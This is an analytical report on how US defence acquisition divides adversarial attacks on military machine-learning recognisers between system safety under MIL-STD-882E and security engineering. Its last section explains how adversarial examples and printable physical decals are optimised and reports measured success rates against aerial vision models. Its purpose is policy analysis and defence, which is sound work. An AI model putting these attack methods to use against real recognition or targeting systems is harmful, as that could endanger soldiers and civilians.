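# Adversarial manipulation of military machine learning: safety hazard or security threat?

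## How do US weapons programs separate accidents from attacks?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, develops and buys weapons through acquisition programs. Each program's manager is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager also has to keep the weapon from accidentally killing or injuring people and protect it from enemies. Different specialists do these two jobs. System safety specialists find hazards in the weapon and reduce their risk to a level an authority will accept. System security engineering specialists protect the weapon against deliberate attacks, including sabotage, theft of its design, tampering with its parts and break-ins to its software.

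For most weapons, accidents are easy to distinguish from attacks. A rocket motor igniting on a hot day is an accident, while a foreign agent planting a doctored chip in the guidance section is an attack. Machine learning makes the distinction harder. A machine-learning component is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A typical military example is a recogniser that sorts the vehicles in a camera image by type. It will sometimes mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one without any interference. An enemy may also be able to cause the same mistake on purpose, and in either case the people in the truck could be killed.

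### System safety and MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers on US programs follow MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), which the Department of Defense issued on 11 May 2012 and amended on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists the amended text as current; the oldest edition it lists dates from July 1969. The amendment changed at least one part of the stated scope, replacing a reference to a single instruction for the officials who may accept risk with a reference to a series of instructions. Hales's *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023), a conference briefing, discusses the amendment together with the department's plan for reducing harm to civilians.

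Anyone who works under the standard must use its definitions. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, damage or loss. A mishap is the event itself, and the definition covers only "unintentional" harm, which matters when an enemy is involved. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. If a loaded launcher could fire while its crew stands in front of it, that condition is the hazard, the crew's death would be the mishap, and a worn switch or a faulty line of code might be the causal factor. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

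The work runs through eight steps, though engineers often go back and repeat some of them:

1. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and which requirements apply.
2. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the surroundings, with the help of accident records from similar systems.
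3. They rate the severity and the probability of each possible mishap.
4. They list measures that might reduce the risk and estimate how much each would help.
5. They choose measures and put them in place.
6. They check by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the measures work.
7. An official with the right authority accepts whatever risk remains.
8. The program office keeps watching for new or changed hazards for as long as the system is in service.

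In the fourth step, engineers must follow an order of preference. The best measure is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that make a mishap less severe or less likely, engineered devices that interrupt it, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The department advises against relying on that last group alone where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, the two worst severity categories.

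The program records every hazard in a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open. Each entry includes at least the possible mishap, the initial risk, the target risk, the measures that engineers considered and chose, the evidence that those measures worked, and the decision to accept the remaining risk. If nobody enters a particular way of fooling a recogniser as a hazard or a causal factor, nobody on the safety side has to rate its risk, reduce it or formally accept it.

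### Ratings and signatures

Mishaps fall into four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day or more of work or cause a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million. Anything less severe is Negligible.

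For probability there are five working levels, from Frequent (likely to happen often in the life of one item) down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning can move a hazard there. The department prefers real data on how often something happens and allows verbal descriptions where such data are missing. Engineers then read the risk level from this matrix:

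| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard goes in the first column if it could cause even one death. For a weapon that might fire on its own side, the severity is therefore fixed, and the risk rating depends only on probability. The risk is still Medium when the probability is rated Improbable.

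The rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, the program manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programs. High risks require acceptance by the component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service or defence agency, or by the Defense Acquisition Executive, who holds the equivalent post for the whole department. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must formally concur. All of this must happen before the program exposes anyone to the hazard.

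According to a 2012 briefing at a National Defense Industrial Association conference, a risk acceptance also holds only for a given system configuration and a given set of operating conditions, so one hazard may need several acceptances over the years. On a plain reading, retraining a recogniser on new images changes its configuration. An enemy's new way of fooling it arguably changes the operating conditions, even though the software is the same as when the acceptance was signed.

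### Why software gets a different treatment

The probability half of the rating works tolerably well for valves and switches, which fail at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and the Department of Defense concedes that working out the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and cannot be done from past data. Engineers therefore assess how much control the software has over something dangerous instead.

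Programs assign software to one of five control categories. Category 1 software controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anyone to detect an error and intervene before it causes harm. Category 2 software also controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to catch errors. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap. Category 3 software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition. Category 4 software only informs an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

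The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (autonomous) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 (semi-autonomous) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 (redundant, fault-tolerant) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (influential) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 (no safety impact) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

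A hypothetical gun turret on a troop carrier uses a recogniser to pick out enemy vehicles, then aims at them. A separate interlock delays each shot long enough for the crew to cancel it. A wrong choice of target could kill friendly soldiers, so the severity is Catastrophic. The interlock gives time for an independent check, so the control category is 2. The table entry for this combination is 1.

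That index sets the level of rigor, meaning how deeply the program must analyse and test the software. At index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. At index 2, it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 4 it only has to do the safety testing. If a program skips work that index 1 calls for, its engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. The department states explicitly that the index is not itself a measure of risk.

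It is unclear how well this fits a trained model. The department's definition of software covers computer data as well as instructions, so a trained model's numerical parameters seem to fall under it. But the code that runs a neural network can be short and free of errors, while the behaviour that matters depends on millions of parameters that no reviewer can read line by line. Most of the assurance then has to come from testing, and the short description of the work at index 1 does not mention inputs designed by an enemy. A careful test team might include them, but a team that took "safety-specific" to mean fog, glare and mud on the lens would also satisfy the description.

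The web page *System Safety Engineering*, from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, calls further development of the discipline imperative because of autonomy and artificial intelligence. It also lists a joint working group that has been responsible for updating MIL-STD-882E since September 2021. An organisation chart that DeLuca showed at a 2024 conference includes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office among the group's specialist members.

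### System security engineering and the program protection plan

Security engineers follow the Department of Defense's DoDI 5000.83, *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2020, amended May 2021). They start from a person or state that means harm, rather than from a dangerous condition as safety engineers do. The instruction's procedures begin by listing what these "threat actors" do. They steal research and designs, gain access to classified and operational information, insert flaws in hardware or software or exploit existing ones, and subvert weapons and the systems that support them.

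The lead systems engineer asks intelligence and counterintelligence agencies to assess the threats to the program. Engineers identify the functions essential to the mission, consider how someone might abuse the system, and look for weaknesses in the design, the interfaces and the supply chain. They then choose countermeasures, such as trusted suppliers for critical parts, tools that scan software for vulnerabilities, a design that isolates functions from one another, or anti-tamper features that hinder an enemy who captures the weapon and takes it apart.

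The main product of program protection is the program protection plan, which records a program's threats, vulnerabilities and countermeasures, along with its planning for export and foreign involvement. The plan includes a cybersecurity strategy as an appendix. Engineers should update the plan after any contract award and whenever they learn of significant threat activity or a compromise. The Department of Defense (2011) told every acquisition program to submit a plan and described program protection as its holistic approach to delivering trusted systems. The rule has since loosened a little. Reed (2023) explained in a conference briefing that every program must consider protection but that business systems and service contracts do not need a plan.

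The department's instructions differ slightly on who writes the program protection plan. DoDI 5000.83 assigns it to the lead systems engineer, while the later Department of Defense instruction on engineering assigns it to the program manager, for whom that engineer works. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the plan for the biggest programs, those on which the Defense Acquisition Executive makes the milestone decisions. For most others, approval is delegated to the component acquisition executive or someone that executive designates. The signature page in an older Department of Defense template, *PPP Outline and Guidance* (2011), shows the usual order, in which the program manager submits the plan, the program executive officer concurs, and more senior officials approve it.

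In the safety process, an official signs to accept a specific hazard with its own risk rating, in effect agreeing that people may be exposed to it. In the security process, an official approves a plan that must cover threats, weaknesses and countermeasures, but need not rate the risk of each possible death or name an official to accept it.

### The Risk Management Framework

Weapons with computers in them also need an authority to operate, which DoD grants through its Risk Management Framework. This is the process for choosing and checking cybersecurity controls, safeguards such as access restrictions or activity logs. *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (Kroger, 2026), a guest article from a software company, lists the steps: prepare, categorise the system, select and implement controls, assess whether they work, authorise the system on the basis of the actual risk, and keep monitoring.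 In the civilian framework on which DoD modelled its own, a senior "authorizing official" signs the authority to operate and so accepts the security risk for the organisation.

In Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), Rachel Bondi, a technology officer at the Navy's information warfare command, compared the process to a building inspection ("is it up to code?") and said much of it consists of ticking boxes. The Department of War (2025) had already faulted the "previous" Risk Management Framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. It did so on 24 September 2025, when it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases, from design to operations, and ten tenets, including automation and continuous monitoring.

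Trade journalists, including Sivesind (2025) in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*, reported that the construct replaces the framework. The change looks less complete from inside the Navy. Federal News Network reported in February 2026 that the department had yet to release its update to the framework, and that Bondi was still submitting suggestions for what she called "RMFNext". It seems safest to say that the department has announced the successor, but that programs were still using much of the old process in early 2026.

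Bondi also said she would rather measure three things: how fast defenders can act on an adversary in the system, remove the adversary, and return to normal. These measures make sense for a network, but they assume an intruder, and an enemy may not need to enter the system to fool a recogniser.

### Three kinds of attack on a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, a soldier might fix patterned panels to a tank so that a drone's image-recognition model labels it a civilian lorry. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that the system accepts as real. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites, for instance, can make a guided weapon miscalculate its position. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An enemy could do this by slipping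 wrongly labelled pictures into the set a contractor uses to train an image-recognition model. How often such attacks succeed against military equipment is a separate question that has been tested extensively.

Poisoning is the easiest of these attacks to classify as a security threat. DoDI 5000.83 warns of people who compromise software in the supply chain to trigger failures later, which comes close to describing a poisoned model. The patterned panels are harder to classify this way, because the enemy has changed only the appearance of an object on the battlefield, as armies have always done with paint and netting. Nobody has stolen a password or altered a file, and the camera and software work as built. A program could treat the recogniser's weakness as a software vulnerability, which belongs in the protection plan, or just as reasonably as a causal factor (a mechanism that turns a dangerous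 condition into a death), which belongs in the hazard tracking system.

A safety engineer working on the troop carrier's turret would start with dead friendly soldiers and work back through the ways the gun could come to point at them: a wrong label, a stuck interlock, or a crew that reacts too late. A security engineer would start with a hostile army and work forward through what it wants and what it can reach. If both are thorough, they will both examine the recogniser. But the safety engineer may stop at "wrong label" without asking whether somebody caused it, and the security engineer may protect the model file, the supplier and the network without considering what will appear in front of the camera.

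The lead systems engineer and the program manager are in a position to notice the gap. The engineer has to build system safety into the engineering work and also looks after program protection, and the program manager oversees both. The Department of Defense asks the disciplines to coordinate, since a measure that suits only one of them may create hazards in another, but it does not intend to make safety staff responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines. A program manager with busy safety and security teams could reasonably assume that one of them is dealing with the recogniser.

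Suppose the turret fires on friendly troops because an enemy found a way to make its recogniser mistake them for enemy armour. It would be unclear whose failure this was. The safety engineers can show that they rated the risk of a wrong label, tested for it in rain and dust, and obtained the required signature. The security engineers can show that nobody broke in, that every part came from a trusted supplier, and that the system had its authority to operate.

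## Does MIL-STD-882 exclude hostile action?

MIL-STD-882E has no clause that excludes hostile action or assigns it to another discipline. But its definitions describe harm as "unintentional" and events as "unplanned". If an enemy fools the turret's recogniser and the gun kills friendly soldiers, the enemy planned the event and intended the deaths, but the gun's owners did neither. Whether the deaths count as a mishap depends on whose plans and intentions matter, which the definitions don't specify.

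### Intent in the editions from 1977 to 2012

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) defines a mishap as an "unplanned event or series of events" that results in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. It defines a hazard as an existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap. The department's example is that fuel is not a hazard in itself, but fuel in an undesired location is. The example applies whether the fuel leaked through a worn seal or a saboteur opened a valve. If the saboteur then lights the fuel, however, the fire is hard to call unplanned. The spilled fuel therefore fits the definition of a hazard more easily than the fire fits the definition of a mishap.

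The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) kept the word "unplanned" in its definition of a mishap, added damage to the environment, and ended the definition with the one-word sentence "Accident." It redefined a hazard as a condition that is "prerequisite to a mishap". Few people would call sabotage an accident, so this set of definitions leaves the least room for hostile action of the three compared here. The statement of purpose leaves more room, because it lists system design, hazardous materials, advancing technologies and new techniques as sources of hazards without suggesting that the list is complete.

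The Department of Defense opens both *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) and the 2012 edition by describing its aim as designing safety into systems, consistent with the mission. The word "accidental" appears in the 2000 foreword and twice in the 2012 foreword, once for death, injury and illness and once for damage to systems and property.

The 2012 edition, 882E, also dropped the one-word sentence "Accident." from its definitions, moved "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard, and added "unintentional" to the definition of a mishap.

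| Edition | Hazard | Mishap | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 882A (1977) | A condition that can result in a mishap | An "unplanned event" | Freedom from harmful conditions |
| 882C (1993) | A condition "prerequisite to a mishap" | An "unplanned event", also called an "Accident" | The same, with harm to the environment added |
| 882E (2012) | A condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" | An event resulting in "unintentional" harm | The same as in 1993 |

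There is little evidence that the drafters added "unintentional" to address hostile action. The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) hosted a 2012 briefing on the new definitions, which had grown from 14 to 49. None of the reasons the speakers gave for the changes concerned hostile action. They said the drafters had brought in software terms from a joint handbook, added terms for environmental hazards and risk acceptance, and removed or revised terms that no longer matched acquisition policy.

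MIL-STD-882's definition of "safety" has hardly changed since 1977 and has never mentioned intent. The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage, so a turret that an enemy can turn on friendly troops is not safe, whoever is to blame. But this definition has little effect on what a program must do, because finding hazards, rating risk and accepting it all depend on the definition of a mishap, and therefore on the question of intent.

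### Whose intention counts?

On the narrow reading of "mishap", harm that anyone intended is not a mishap. An enemy meant the soldiers to die, so their deaths are an act of war, for someone other than the safety engineer to deal with. On the wider reading, only the intentions of the system's owners matter. They did not mean their gun to kill their own soldiers, so the deaths are a mishap.

The wider reading has a good explanation for the word "unintentional" in the definition of a mishap. Weapons cause death and damage on purpose, so if a mishap were any event that resulted in death or destruction, every missile that hit its target would count as one. A safety standard for weapons needs some word to separate the intended effects from the rest, and "unintentional" does this without referring to enemies.

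A second sentence in the definition supports the same reading. In 882E, the Department of Defense adds that a mishap includes "negative environmental impacts from planned events". These events must be the owner's own activities, such as test firings or the disposal of old ammunition. If "planned" means planned by the owner, it is natural to read "unintentional" in the preceding sentence as unintended by the owner.

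Someone defending the narrow reading could also cite this sentence. They would argue that the drafters included a deliberate act in the definition only for the environment, and could have added sabotage or deception in a few more words if they had wanted to.

The wider reading may also cover far too much. No tank crew intends to be hit by an enemy shell, so if only the owner's intentions count, every tank lost in battle looks like a mishap. The safety office would then have to rate the risk from every enemy gun, which would be absurd and would duplicate the work of the people who design armour.

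The source of the danger can answer this worry. The department requires officials to accept risks from "system-related hazards". When an enemy shell destroys a tank, the explosive comes from the enemy. The turret kills soldiers with their own side's gun and ammunition, under the control of their own side's software, and the enemy only triggers it. A sensible version of the wider reading would therefore define a mishap as harm that comes from the system and that its owners did not intend. That definition would cover the turret deaths but not the destroyed tank.

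The 2012 text seems better read as including hostile action, but that is not the only defensible reading. A program office that wanted to exclude hostile action could cite "accidental" in the foreword, the single word "Accident" in the 1993 version, and ordinary English usage.

Even on the narrow reading, the safety engineer cannot ignore the recogniser. It might label a friendly truck as hostile because of dust or a bad camera angle while the gun is loaded. That is a hazard with or without an enemy, so it has to go into the hazard tracking system. The disagreement affects whether the engineers list an enemy's patterned panel among the hazard's causes and whether they take the panel into account when they assign a probability.

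### The missing assignment clause

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882 does not assign hostile action to system security engineering, although the division of labour is often explained that way.

The scope paragraph of MIL-STD-882 covers hazards in systems throughout design, development, test, production, use and disposal, with no exception for hostile acts. The other documents the standard incorporates are a NATO publication and a US handbook on software safety, an instruction on acquisition, and an instruction on reporting mishaps. None is a security document. The word "security" seems to occur only once, in the definition of a system specification, which lists security and privacy requirements as one item among the specification's contents.

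The claim may come from a sentence in the general requirements, where the department says it does not intend to make safety staff responsible for hazard management in other disciplines. This could be read as leaving hostile action to security staff, but the sentence names no discipline. It also appears in the foreword, just after the examples of fire protection engineers, occupational health professionals and environmental engineers, who all deal with accidents, pollution or illness.

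The lists of disciplines in the optional tasks are more revealing. A task in this standard is a block of work that a contractor must do only if the contract calls for it by number. Three of them tell the contractor to explain how safety work will connect with other specialists:

- Task 101, on the basic hazard effort, names configuration control and data management, reliability, maintainability, and human systems integration (designing equipment around the people who use it). It also names program management, testing, logistics, finance and contracting.
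- Task 102, on the safety program plan, gives logistics, maintainability, quality assurance, reliability, human factors, transportability and medical support as examples.
- Task 103, on the broader hazard management plan, gives twelve examples of disciplines that use the system safety method, from range safety to industrial hygiene, and a further group that includes software development and system integration.

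A contractor following Task 101 therefore has to explain how the safety engineers will work with the finance staff, but not how they will work with the security engineers. Most of these lists are only examples, so a contractor can add security. But three lists omit it, and a busy contractor will probably start with what is listed.

The lists come closest to mentioning an enemy in human systems integration, which appears on two of the three. The department's definition of that term includes "personnel survivability", which in military engineering usually covers the chances of surviving enemy fire. A safety engineer may well have a colleague who thinks about enemies, but that colleague is concerned with the people in the vehicle, not the software that aims its gun.

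The later tasks contain no assignment either. They cover operating and support hazards, health hazards, failed functions, hazards that arise when systems are linked, environmental damage, safety reports, test planning, engineering changes, verification, and data on explosives and their disposal. None of them mentions an enemy or a security office. The two appendices, which are guidance only, also contain no assignment.

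### What the 2023 amendment changed

The department issued Change 1 in 2023, when attacks on machine learning were already well known, so the amendment could have settled the matter. Its purpose, however, was to add the protection of civilians. Hales's conference briefing lists the changes. The foreword gained a commitment to "mitigating risk of civilian harm" and added planners for civilian harm to the specialists who should use the method. The definitions gained an entry for civilian harm, and the examples of requirements that every program must look for now include those on civilian harm.

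She described the remaining changes as minor. They include a distribution statement, contractually binding language in one paragraph, and a reformatted and clarified version of the system safety requirements in paragraph 4.2. Nothing she listed concerns security. She did not quote the new paragraph 4.2, which is where the standard would most naturally assign hostile acts to another discipline, but it would be odd to call that a clarification. The amended scope paragraph, which GlobalSpec reprints, has no exception for hostile acts.

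The definition of civilian harm, which DeLuca and Vega's 2024 briefing places at paragraph 3.2.4, covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities". Like the definition of safety, it doesn't mention intent. Suppose an enemy disguises a civilian bus so that a drone's recogniser mistakes it for a missile launcher, and the drone destroys the bus. The passengers' deaths are civilian harm under this definition, regardless of who intended them.

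Since 2023, therefore, harm during battle can be a concern for safety engineers under the standard. The department's action plan on civilian harm called for safety reviews to cover features such as aborting a weapon after launch and adjusting the size of an explosion. These features would also help against deception, since an abort command can save the people in the bus whether fog or an enemy caused the wrong label. The action plan has an objective on reducing target misidentification, but the amendment came from a different one, on understanding the civilian environment.

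This does not help the soldiers in front of the turret, because they are not civilians. Hales listed no change to the definition of a mishap. Her briefing lists a future edition, 882F, among the next steps, but DeLuca explained that the working group could instead recommend cancelling the standard.

### Where the division does come from

The division between safety and security rests on the definitions and on a separate set of security documents. MIL-STD-1785, a standard for managing a system security engineering program, was once the security counterpart of 882. The department later turned it into a handbook, MIL-HDBK-1785, which offers guidance but does not bind a contractor on its own. DoDI 5000.83 contains the current rules on program protection, and its procedures begin with "threat actors".

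Readers can reasonably infer that hostile action belongs to security, because security engineers cover deliberate attack in their own documents and safety engineers define their subject in words that suggest accidents. But that inference is weaker than an explicit assignment. If there were an explicit clause, a safety engineer who found a way to fool the recogniser would know where to report it. As it stands, the engineer has to decide whether the finding is a hazard, and may drop it because it looks like someone else's responsibility.

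### Wording that lets an attack back in

The mandatory part of MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to consider a system's intended use and "operational environment" when they look for hazards. A weapon is intended for fighting, and the environment in which it fights normally contains an enemy. US military doctrine also uses "operational environment" to mean everything that affects an operation, including the adversary.

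A sceptic could read "operational environment" more narrowly, but the mandatory text does not limit the phrase in this way, and the two meanings are compatible. The department explains in any detail what a description of the operational environment should contain only in Task 207, on health hazards. That description covers how and where people will use and maintain the equipment, along with noise, vibration, shock and blast, waves for ships and terrain for land vehicles. An engineer who has written many such descriptions may think of the environment as weather and ground.

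The definition of causal factors may also leave room for hostile action, because it covers mechanisms that trigger a hazard and does not mention intent. Task 106, on the hazard tracking system, gives hardware, software, human and operational environment as examples of causes. An enemy's patterned panel could count as part of the operational environment. The "human" category is a less likely fit for an enemy, because elsewhere in the tasks the department treats the human as a component of the system, which suggests the crew.

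The mandatory list of what a tracking system must hold has no general entry for causes, which appears only in optional tasks such as 101, 106 and 201. But the department requires programs to record everything that software contributes to risk, even if the contract cites no tasks. The entry for the turret would therefore have to mention that a wrong label from the recogniser could make the gun fire on a friendly vehicle. The department does not specify whether the contractor must also record what could produce the wrong label, so an entry that mentioned the wrong label but not an enemy might be enough.

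The phrase in Appendix B that best fits a deceived recogniser is "normal or credible off-nominal operations or tests". It comes from example criteria for rating a software defect that appears in such conditions. The department does not define "off-nominal", but an enemy's interference with what the camera sees is surely not normal, and in a war it is credible. The rating then depends on how many independent interlocks or human actions still stand between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if there are none, Serious if there is one, Medium if there are two, and Low if there are three.

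If the turret's interlock counts as a single barrier, a defect in the recogniser would rate as Serious. The rating is the same whether glare or an enemy caused the wrong label, because the engineer counts barriers and does not consider what triggered the defect. But the appendix is guidance, so a program can ignore it. The criteria also start from a "defect" in the software's design or implementation, and a contractor may insist that a recogniser that meets its specification has none.

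Other provisions help once the weapon is in service. The department acknowledges that a program may then discover a new hazard, or find that a known risk is higher than people thought, through accident reports, users or "other sources". In either case an official has to accept the revised risk. As worded, "other sources" could include an intelligence report about a new deception. If the contract includes Task 304, the contractor must also examine each report of a software deficiency for new hazards, and a soldier's report that a certain pattern confuses the recogniser could start that process. Task 401 tells the contractor to consider "induced or simulated failures" when testing safety features, and a tester can induce a failure by holding a patterned panel in front of the camera.

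The surest way to cover hostile action is to write security into the contract. For Tasks 101, 102 and 103, the government has to specify which functional disciplines the task will address. A program manager could include system security engineering, and the contractor would then have to plan for it. This requires no new policy or particular reading of "unintentional", but the manager has to notice the problem before the contract goes out.

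### Insensitive munitions

Safety engineers already deal with one danger that enemies cause on purpose. Insensitive munitions are bombs, shells and missiles that react mildly when struck or heated, for instance by burning instead of detonating. The tests include shooting bullets and fragments at the munition. 882E lists insensitive-munitions requirements as its first example of what a program must identify and pass on to its suppliers. It also lists insensitive-munitions tests as an example of the special tests that a contractor must identify when writing a safety program plan.

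Bullets and fragments on a battlefield usually come from someone who wants to do harm, but the test engineer needs to know only how the munition reacts to them, not who fired them or why. If a fragment from a hostile attack sets off a ship's own missiles, the crew may be killed by their own weapons, much like the soldiers in front of the turret. The department treats the missile's reaction as a safety matter, which fits the reading of a mishap as harm that comes from the system and that its owners did not intend.

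The insensitive-munitions rules come from outside MIL-STD-882, which only directs programs to find and apply them. They show that the safety process can address hostile causes when a written requirement calls for it, but not that engineers must look for such causes without one.

The comparison also fails for a technical reason. Bullets of the calibre and speed used in a test will behave in much the same way in a war. An enemy can bring a bigger gun, but cannot redesign an ordinary bullet around a secret weakness of one explosive. But a pattern that fools a recogniser may be designed around that model's weaknesses, and an enemy that learns which patterns the testers used can look for another. Passing a fixed set of altered images is therefore much weaker evidence than passing a fixed set of impacts.

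Part of the approach does apply to the turret. Designers of insensitive munitions accept that a fragment may hit the weapon and concentrate on limiting what happens next. The turret's designers could likewise accept that the recogniser will sometimes be wrong and limit what the gun can do in response to a wrong label. The delay that lets the crew cancel a shot is one such limit.

### Nuclear surety

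Nuclear surety is the department's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper control. It covers both accidents and deliberate unauthorised acts. Programs must have measures to prevent a nuclear explosion if a weapon is in a crash or fire, and to stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without authority. Nuclear surety has only a slight connection with 882E. An optional task requires contractors to support nuclear safety boards, among other reviews, and Appendix B lists a nuclear safety cross-check among possible software tests.

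The nuclear weapons program is the clearest example of how one program can deal with both accidents and hostile acts. Its engineers start with the outcome they must prevent, an unauthorized nuclear explosion, and block the ways it could happen, whether the cause is lightning or a disloyal officer. A device that keeps electrical power away from the detonators can help against both.

The department's rules for nuclear weapons also give some support to the opposite conclusion, that MIL-STD-882 does not cover hostile action. The department wrote special rules to cover deliberate acts and accidents under one program instead of relying on the general standard, which might suggest that the standard was not enough. But it is at least as likely that nuclear weapons got their own rules because they are so dangerous, and that nobody was thinking about the definition of a mishap.

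Nuclear surety has a serious weakness as a model for a recogniser. Guards, locks, codes and the rule that no one works alone are effective for nuclear weapons because an intruder generally has to reach the weapon or its controls. Someone trying to fool the turret's recogniser only needs to put something in view of the camera, which they can do from outside the fence. A nuclear weapon also spends almost all of its life inert, and its designers can block any attempt to arm it without the right code. The recogniser has to respond to whatever appears in front of it while the turret is on, and it has no code with which to authenticate what it sees, such as a patterned panel on a truck.

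## How are military machine-learning components attacked, and how often does it succeed?

A patterned panel in front of the turret's camera will not always fool the recogniser. Researchers have measured how often such attacks work, mostly on ordinary cars, consumer drones and models anyone can download, because outsiders can seldom test an army's equipment. The measured success rates range from zero to 100%, and much of that variation is due to distance, viewing angle and the attacker's knowledge of the model.

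An attacker with white-box access has a copy of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how any change to an input will affect the output. An attacker with black-box access has no copy, and usually designs the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the real one. Military models are normally secret, so black-box access seems more realistic, although an enemy could capture a weapon and extract its model. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper from a US defence and intelligence working group, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) singled out attacks that carry over from one model to another as especially interesting for government, because its models may not be openly available.

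### How adversarial examples work

A developer trains a recogniser by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. In the standard form of the problem, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

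Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel small, so a person may not notice it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "enemy armour" for a friendly truck, replaces y with that label and makes the loss as small as possible instead. In both cases, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the model's output.

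To alter the pixels directly, the attacker must get into the camera, the data link or the software, which is the sort of break-in that cybersecurity controls exist to stop. Without a break-in, the attacker has to change the scene. A patch or a coat of paint can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the image and the camera may see it from anywhere. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern p that raises the average loss over many possible views v of the scene:

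maximise the average of L(f(v(x, p)), y) over many views v

Physical patterns also have limits that digital changes don't. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) note in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that a printer can reproduce only some colours, a decal on a vehicle's roof has to fit on one flat panel, and a camera high above it cannot resolve fine detail. In one of their settings, each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide.

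The need to cover many views may hinder the attacker more than any of these. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated overhead images, and all 24 succeeded. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle succeeded on 42% of the same images. On average, the tailored decals also erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3% for the general one. Tailoring a decal this way requires knowing exactly which picture the camera will take, and nobody on a battlefield knows that in advance.

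### Patches seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues ran their main tests in a simulator, with a camera 19 to 63 metres above the ground. The attacker had white-box access to two models. One was a segmentation model, which decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a vehicle. The other was a detector, which draws boxes around objects. The decal's success against the segmentation model fell steeply with height and angle:

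| Camera height, near-overhead views | Success | Angle from vertical, all heights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 10–20° | 23% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 30–40° | 7% |
| | | 40–50° | 4% |
| | | 50–60° | 1% |
| | | 60–70° | 0% |

Light mattered less, with success ranging from 11% in the evening to 17% in the morning. Success depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1% to 88% at the most favourable angles across the segmentation models in the study, most of which the attacker had not used to design the decal. An enemy who cannot examine the target model cannot know where in that range the success rate will fall.

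Limiting the decal to colours that a real printer had produced did not reliably weaken the attack. Against three of six conventional segmentation models, the restricted decal was stronger than one designed from a generic set of colours. Neither of the two explanations tested, that the printer's colours were duller or that there were fewer of them, fitted the results. Designers therefore cannot assume that printing will ruin an attack.

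The detectors were much harder to fool. The attack made them lose 3% to 7% of the vehicles, but a comparison decal of the same size made them lose 1% to 5%. The optimised pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the loss from the comparison decal. These results are mildly reassuring about the turret, because its recogniser has to pick out separate vehicles and is therefore more likely to be a detector than a segmentation model.

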